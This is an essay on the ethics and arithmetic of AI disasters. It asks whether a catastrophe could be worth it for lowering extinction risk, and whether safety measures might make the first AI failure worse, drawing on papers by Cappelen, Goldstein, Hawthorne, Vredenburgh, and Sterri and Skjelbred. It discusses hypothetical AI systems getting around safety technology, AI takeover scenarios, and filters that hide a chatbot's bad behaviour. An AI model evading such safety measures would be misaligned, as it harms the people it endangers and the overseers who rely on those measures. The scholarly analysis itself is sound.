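### Do future generations count?

The figure of 25.9 percent excludes everything that happens before year 30. The table includes those years and gives the break-even loss for a disaster today that halves the hazard. It assumes that every year of human survival has equal value before discounting, and that the danger from AI ends after 30 years.

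| Yearly discount rate | Only the next thirty years count | All years count, permanent loss | All years count, loss ends after thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 13.0% | 25.9% | No limit |
| 1% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| 2% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 38% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 13.0% | 16% |

Discounting lowers the break-even loss, and so does ignoring future generations, because the harm starts at once while most of the extra survival comes later.

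How long the harm lasts matters even more. A permanent loss also affects future generations, so counting them makes both the harm and the benefit larger. But if the world fully recovers after thirty years, people born later get the benefit without the harm. With almost no discounting, halving the extinction hazard would then justify thirty years of misery for everyone alive. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt that future generations should count for so much, and it is at least a reason to check whether the world would fully recover.

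### Damage that lasts

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats restoring society after a failure as a separate question from preventing the failure. It also says that anyone who predicts an existential outcome has to explain how it would become permanent despite the remaining chances of survival or recovery. Anyone who expects a disaster to do good similarly has to explain how the survivors would still be able to govern themselves, because the benefit depends on it.

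Suppose the disaster has a 10 percent permanent toll and some chance of causing a collapse from which people never recover. In the 30-year example, the benefit disappears if that chance is above about 18 percent.

A disaster could also do harm by weakening institutions, even without a collapse. If damage to governments multiplies the extinction hazard by 1.5 while caution halves it, the break-even loss falls from 25.9 to 13.9 percent. If the caution wears off after five years but the damage lasts, the disaster raises the total risk, as in the earlier example, so there is no break-even loss.

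The damage might also make other dangers worse. *Automation and Its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) describes how mass unemployment caused by AI could do this. Skilled people without work might be more willing to misuse AI, an authoritarian backlash could make international cooperation harder, and rising tension between countries could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. A large AI disaster could plausibly have the same effects.

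Even a small permanent increase in other extinction risks matters greatly to people who care about the distant future. Suppose the disaster halves the danger from AI but permanently adds 0.1 percent a year to the risk of extinction from other causes. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the added risk lowers the break-even loss from 22.0 to 14.5 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the disaster does more harm than good even with no direct toll, because the added risk continues for centuries after the danger from AI has ended. The people most likely to accept a temporary disaster for the sake of future generations should therefore worry most about whether its damage would last.

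### Can a disaster be a good thing?

If the formula is right, some disasters have positive expected value. With the original numbers, a disaster that killed a million people would have zero net expected value if it lowered the annual extinction hazard from 2 percent to 1.9996 percent. By the same arithmetic, a similarly small rise in the hazard would do as much harm as the million deaths.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate the problem with an imaginary case in *AI Survival Stories*. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, because an accident might have led to a ban on more powerful AI. They add that a particular accident may still be worth preventing,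 since it would do direct harm and might barely affect the chance of a ban.

An accident that makes a ban on dangerous AI research more likely reduces the risk of extinction more when humanity is less likely to survive in other ways. In one model, humanity survives if AI hits a technical limit, if governments ban dangerous research, if powerful AI has harmless goals, or if people can reliably detect and disable harmful systems. An optimist who gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, puts the risk of destruction at 6.25 percent, while a pessimist who gives each a 10 percent chance puts it at 66 percent. If an accident raised the chance of a ban by 25 percentage points, it would cut the optimist's estimate by about 3 points and the pessimist's by about 18.

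None of this means that anyone should cause or permit an accident. People can be glad that thalidomide led to a stronger drug law without thinking that Frances Kelsey should have approved the drug to speed the law up. Judging that an event had good consequences does not settle whether someone may bring it about, which depends on what people may do to others.

For a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, the two questions are closer together. If a regulator knew that one accident would prevent extinction, and that nothing else would, letting it happen would be right. One argument for this also appeals to the victims' own interests. Suppose a disaster would kill 1 percent of people at random and halve the extinction hazard. Each person's chance of surviving the next thirty years, leaving aside ordinary causes of death, would rise from 54.9 to 73.3 percent, so everyone would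 have a selfish reason to accept the gamble in advance.

A defender of individual rights can answer that nobody has accepted it. Real victims also wouldn't be a random sample. They might be the patients of one hospital network or the residents of one city, who would suffer all of the harm that makes everyone else safer.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) imagines a regulator who enforces safety rules weakly because it believes that only an accident can win support for a ban. This regulator intends the harm as a way of helping others, so it seems to use the victims merely as a means. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm that you foresee but don't intend, so a regulator who loosened the same rules to promote economic growth might escape this objection. But nobody would then be aiming for an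 accident of the right size, so Vredenburgh concludes that survival would depend largely on luck.

Some rights-based views allow exceptions to rights when the stakes are high enough, and human extinction would surely qualify. But such exceptions are most convincing when the harm is certain to prevent the worse outcome and nothing else would, and the regulator can't know either of these things.

In response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne wrote in December 2025 that they propose putting more work into turning an accident into good policy once it has happened, and that they had never proposed causing one. They also deny that this means allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, which typically applies to someone who is expected to help and knows they could have prevented the accident. Otherwise, they argue, everyone would always be allowing accidents, because nobody does everything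 possible to prevent them.

This is a good defense of people who prepare a bill in advance and campaign for it after a disaster. It works less well for another suggestion in the original paper. The paper says that people who want to make use of accidents may have reason to prefer holding companies liable afterwards to licensing AI before release, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. But we expect regulators to protect the public. A regulator who chose liability for that reason would be allowing accidents in a fairly ordinary sense, even without knowing who would be hurt.

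Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using a less violent kind of harm. They would let AI replace workers quickly, then build an international labor movement to demand a ban. They accept that this is ethically dubious, but point out that society already lets companies replace workers with machines. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt it would work, because they know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The closest example they offer is New Jersey, where drivers still aren't allowed to pump their own gasoline.

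### Cheaper ways to learn the same thing

Even a strict consequentialist has to compare the disaster with the best alternative, and nobody can be sure which response a disaster will produce.

Suppose a disaster today is equally likely to prompt a cautious response that halves the hazard to 0.01 or to raise the hazard to 0.03. The break-even loss is then 4.3 percent, down from 25.9 percent when the hazard is certain to halve. If the chance of the cautious response is 75 percent, the break-even loss is 16.5 percent. If that chance is below about 43 percent, no loss is worth bearing.

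The same caution might arise without a disaster. If a convincing laboratory demonstration would halve the hazard in five years, the disaster's only benefit is to start the response five years earlier, which is worth a loss of 4.9 percent. If the demonstration has only a 50 percent chance of halving the hazard, and otherwise changes nothing, the disaster is worth a loss of 15.4 percent.

The two problems add up. If the disaster has a 75 percent chance of prompting a cautious response and the demonstration has a 50 percent chance, the break-even loss is 4.6 percent. If the disaster also has only a 50 percent chance of prompting one, waiting for the demonstration is better even if the disaster hurts nobody.

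These figures flatter demonstrations a little, because a demonstration can also tempt rivals to speed up. However, the American export controls on Claude Mythos came without any disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also think that a near miss might be enough to produce a ban. (They even consider fake accidents, which could destroy public trust in every later warning if anyone found out.)

Tests are especially useful when danger builds up slowly. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which for years held less and less cash in reserve. They could borrow from one another when they ran short, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. If hospitals, power companies and armies come to depend on AI in the same way, early accidents may cause little alarm,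 and a later one may bring down several systems at once. A stress test could find the weakness before an accident happens.

Unlike tests, a real disaster may still give rival governments an obvious thing to agree on, such as a ban on the particular ability that caused it, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest. But anyone who has welcomed or permitted the disaster would be badly placed to propose that ban. As Sterri and Skjelbred point out, it is hard to use an accident to argue for safety if you did nothing to prevent it.

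### Could safety work make the first failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further and argue that some safety measures may themselves be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher before she falls, so refusing would be kinder.

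Their argument about AI has four premises:

- An AI safety failure is certain to happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

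It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures, but the argument doesn't apply to all safety work. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the next instruments more dangerous. The argument more plausibly applies to training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the chatbot behave better, but Sterri and Skjelbred note that such training has arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI, and so may have sped up its development.

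To see how much depends on the premises, suppose that serious AI failures arrive at a constant yearly rate, and that safety measures lower this rate. Suppose also that the chance that a failure kills everyone rises steadily from zero today to 100 percent in year 30 and stays there. The table gives the risk of extinction under three further assumptions, again with invented numbers.

| Yearly rate of serious failures | Development stops only after a survivable failure | The same, but the danger ends at year 30 | Development never stops, and the danger ends at year 30 |
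|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 77.7% |
| 5% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 52.8% |
| 1% | 86.4% | 12.3% | 13.9% |

In the first column, a failure is certain to happen eventually, and people stop if they survive it. Better safety then makes extinction much more likely, which fits the argument. In the second, people may get through the dangerous period without a failure. Halving the failure rate still raises the risk of extinction slightly, but cutting it by nine tenths lowers the risk a great deal. In the third, people carry on after every failure they survive, so preventing failures always lowers the risk. The argument is therefore strongest if failure is inevitable and people stop after surviving the first one.

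Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, who discuss this reply and two others, answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage. Even if safety and danger grow at the same average rate, danger will sometimes get ahead, and a later lapse will involve a stronger system. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain, particularly if people stop building more powerful systems at some point.

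A second reply is that people could limit the damage instead of preventing the failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug, but doubt that they could cope with a very powerful AI, because undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. They also worry that the measures might delay failure or make its timing less predictable, which could increase the average damage if damage grows steeply with time. But they concede that some measures both delay failure and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff, for example, would help the climber get higher and let her slow her fall.

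The third reply, which they call "holism", considers the whole series of failures instead of only the first. They say it challenges the third premise, but it seems to challenge the second, since a worse first failure need not mean a worse world. In their example, a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack a larger one, but you should obviously still do it. They accept this when the later attacks are certain. But with AI, they say, a small early disaster might make a larger one less likely, and safer-looking systems might attract money that brings the final disaster forward.

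Another version of holism is based on the idea that people learn from failures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb, so taking a longer view changes nothing. That would follow if the climbs were independent, but a fall can change whether and how people climb again. Learning can count for or against safety measures, because an early accident leaves more time to apply its lessons, while a later and larger one may be harder to ignore.

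In a LessWrong thread about the paper, one commenter objected that the main safety measure available is to pause or halt AI development. In the climber analogy, that would mean persuading her to come down, which would make the third premise false. The paper is compatible with this objection, since it mentions a ban on some AI research as a possible conclusion. Another commenter accepted the argument and worried that it applied to their own alignment proposals, but added that people seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising alignment method. If so, withholding such methods may not keep AI at a level where a failure would be survivable.

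In their discussion of *AI Survival Stories*, Sterri and Skjelbred take the concern about preventing accidents seriously, but note that learning to prevent small accidents also teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones. Whether a particular safety measure helps prevent catastrophe therefore depends on whether it still works on much stronger systems. A filter that hides a chatbot's bad behavior until release probably doesn't, but a reliable way to detect deception might.
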